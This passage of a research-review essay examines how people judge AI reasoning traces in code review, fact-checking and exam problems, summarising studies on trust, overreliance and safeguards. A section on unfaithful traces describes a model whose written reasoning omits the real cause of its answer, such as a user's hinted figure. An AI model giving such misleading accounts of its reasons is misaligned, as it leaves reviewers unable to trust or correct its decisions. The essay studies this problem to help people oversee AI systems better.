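Participants' written accounts afterward suggest that many did little checking. Among those with full traces, about 35% described using the AI as their main source of answers, and about 21% described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. Among those with summaries, the figures were about 28% and 29%. Across all groups, people who reported more planning and monitoring of their own thinking overestimated themselves slightly more, so a reviewer's own account of being careful may be weak evidence that they were.

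### Trust ratings and decisions

People respond to the quality of the reasoning they see. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check facts with an AI system that gave reasons for its answers. The reasons were correct or incorrect, and appeared immediately, after a delay or on request. Correct reasons increased people's trust, their confidence and their use of the AI's advice. Timing made no significant difference, though a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

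People also trusted and used the advice more when the wording expressed certainty, and less when it expressed uncertainty. This is a concern for labels because a name such as "verified" may sound like an assurance even if the check beneath it is wrong.

Trust can also make people neglect their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened job applicants with an AI system that showed no, brief or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust but led them to use less of the knowledge that only they had. Code reviewers often have such knowledge, for instance about how the rest of a project will use a function.

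However, higher trust does not always mean more agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience each reviewed nine small Python pull requests. The AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change. It gave no reasons for three changes and added review comments to another three. For the remaining three, reviewers got the comments and could also point at highlighted code to read a detailed explanation.

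| Information with the recommendation | Trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

After adjustment for multiple comparisons, detailed explanations reliably raised trust compared with no reasons, and comments alone reliably raised agreement. The two formats with reasons did not differ reliably in trust or agreement. Review times were similar.

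The comments had short headings with one to three sentences under each, so they somewhat resembled a labeled trace. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comments gave just enough justification to make a recommendation seem reasonable, while the detailed explanations gave reviewers more to question. Every written answer expressing disagreement with the AI's reasoning or uncertainty about it came from a review with detailed explanations. One reviewer overruled the AI because its argument seemed to contradict its recommendation.

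The experiment cannot show whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because every recommendation matched the project's real decision. By that standard, reviewers who agreed with the AI were always right, and the one who overruled it was wrong. A faulty shuffle also paired some pull requests with certain formats more often than with others, so the differences between formats may partly reflect differences in the code.

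### Traces that misreport the model's reasons

A reviewer can check every step of a trace and still not know why the model gave its answer, because the trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies of unfaithful traces, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025).

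Suppose someone asks a model for the area of the bathroom floor and adds, "My contractor says it's 50 square feet." The model might settle on 50 because of that remark, then write out the conversion from inches to feet without mentioning the contractor. The trace could have clear divisions, accurate labels and correct arithmetic. A reviewer could correctly conclude from it that the floor measures 50 square feet, but not that the model would have ignored the contractor's figure if it had been wrong.

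This may not matter for a calculation, because correct steps support the result whatever led the model to write them. It matters more when checking the steps cannot show whether the answer is right. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant for lack of experience, the reviewer can confirm that the applicant has little experience, but not that this is why the model recommended rejection.

Better labels cannot solve this problem, because whoever writes them can see only the text. Asking the model for its reasons first isn't guaranteed to solve it either. Gao and colleagues had their model write its comments before its recommendation to make the two more consistent, but they acknowledge that the comments may still not reflect how the model reached its decision.

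### The cost of checking

The main reply to these concerns is that people often accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh this effort against what they gain from checking, so an explanation that makes checking much easier can reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the AI's answer.

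In a long function, for example, a reviewer might need two minutes to find every line that changes `count`. If labels reduced this to ten seconds, more reviewers might check whether `count` can be zero.

This argument may still be consistent with the highlighting study, where people decided faster but accepted more wrong answers. The highlights only made it easier to check whether the answer used the facts in the question, not to notice that the model had not subtracted ¥84. People may have done the easy check and skipped the harder one. If so, structure reduces overreliance only when it makes the check that would expose the error easier.

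Fernandes and colleagues draw nearly the opposite prediction from Vasconcelos and colleagues' work, namely that explanations should reduce overreliance when they take effort to read. The full traces in their own study did not reduce it. About a tenth of the people who saw the traces complained that they were long or confusing, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". The result fits better with the argument that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier, though the change of model makes this uncertain.

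Structure seems most likely to help reviewers who understand the material, have time to test it and must say where an error is. It is more likely to mislead people who are in a hurry, cannot test the content or only have to accept or reject it. Structure may also increase false alarms. Lim and colleagues recorded more of them with plans and subproblems than with plain steps, although that difference could be chance.

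### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Palod and colleagues studied people who would find it hard to check an AI's answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw the answers in one of five ways.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
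|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. But people accepted wrong answers about as often with a full trace as with no explanation, so the table supports this claim better for one-sided arguments than for full traces. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, seven points fewer than with no explanation. That difference could easily be chance, since there were only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per format and no significance tests.

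How helpful a trace seemed was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. People accepted 87% of answers when they rated the trace as helpful and 36% when they did not. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. This is consistent with a fluency effect, but people may also have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

Arguments against an answer can mislead people too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), model-written arguments raised or lowered people's plausibility ratings, even in matters of common sense. An objection to correct code could therefore cause a false alarm. For the averaging function, a useful objection would be that the condition only tests for an empty list, but count can also be zero when the list contains readings. A model that missed this bug might object to a variable name instead.

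Another safeguard is to show people evidence they can check instead of an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims. When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people who read them were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for those who saw retrieved passages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern when people checked AI answers against a document. Explanations and retrieved passages both made people more efficient, but explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. The paper recommends passages for simple checks and suggests that the whole document may be better for complex ones.

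Encouraging people to pause has had less success. The button in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment was meant to get people to form a tentative answer before they saw the AI's, without requiring them to, and the group that had the button scored lowest. In other studies, cognitive forcing functions, some of which do require people to decide first, have reduced overreliance.

For code, a test result may be the closest equivalent to a retrieved passage, though none of these experiments included one. A test that runs the averaging function on −2 and −5 would fail with a division error, and the reviewer would see the error even if they had believed the label.
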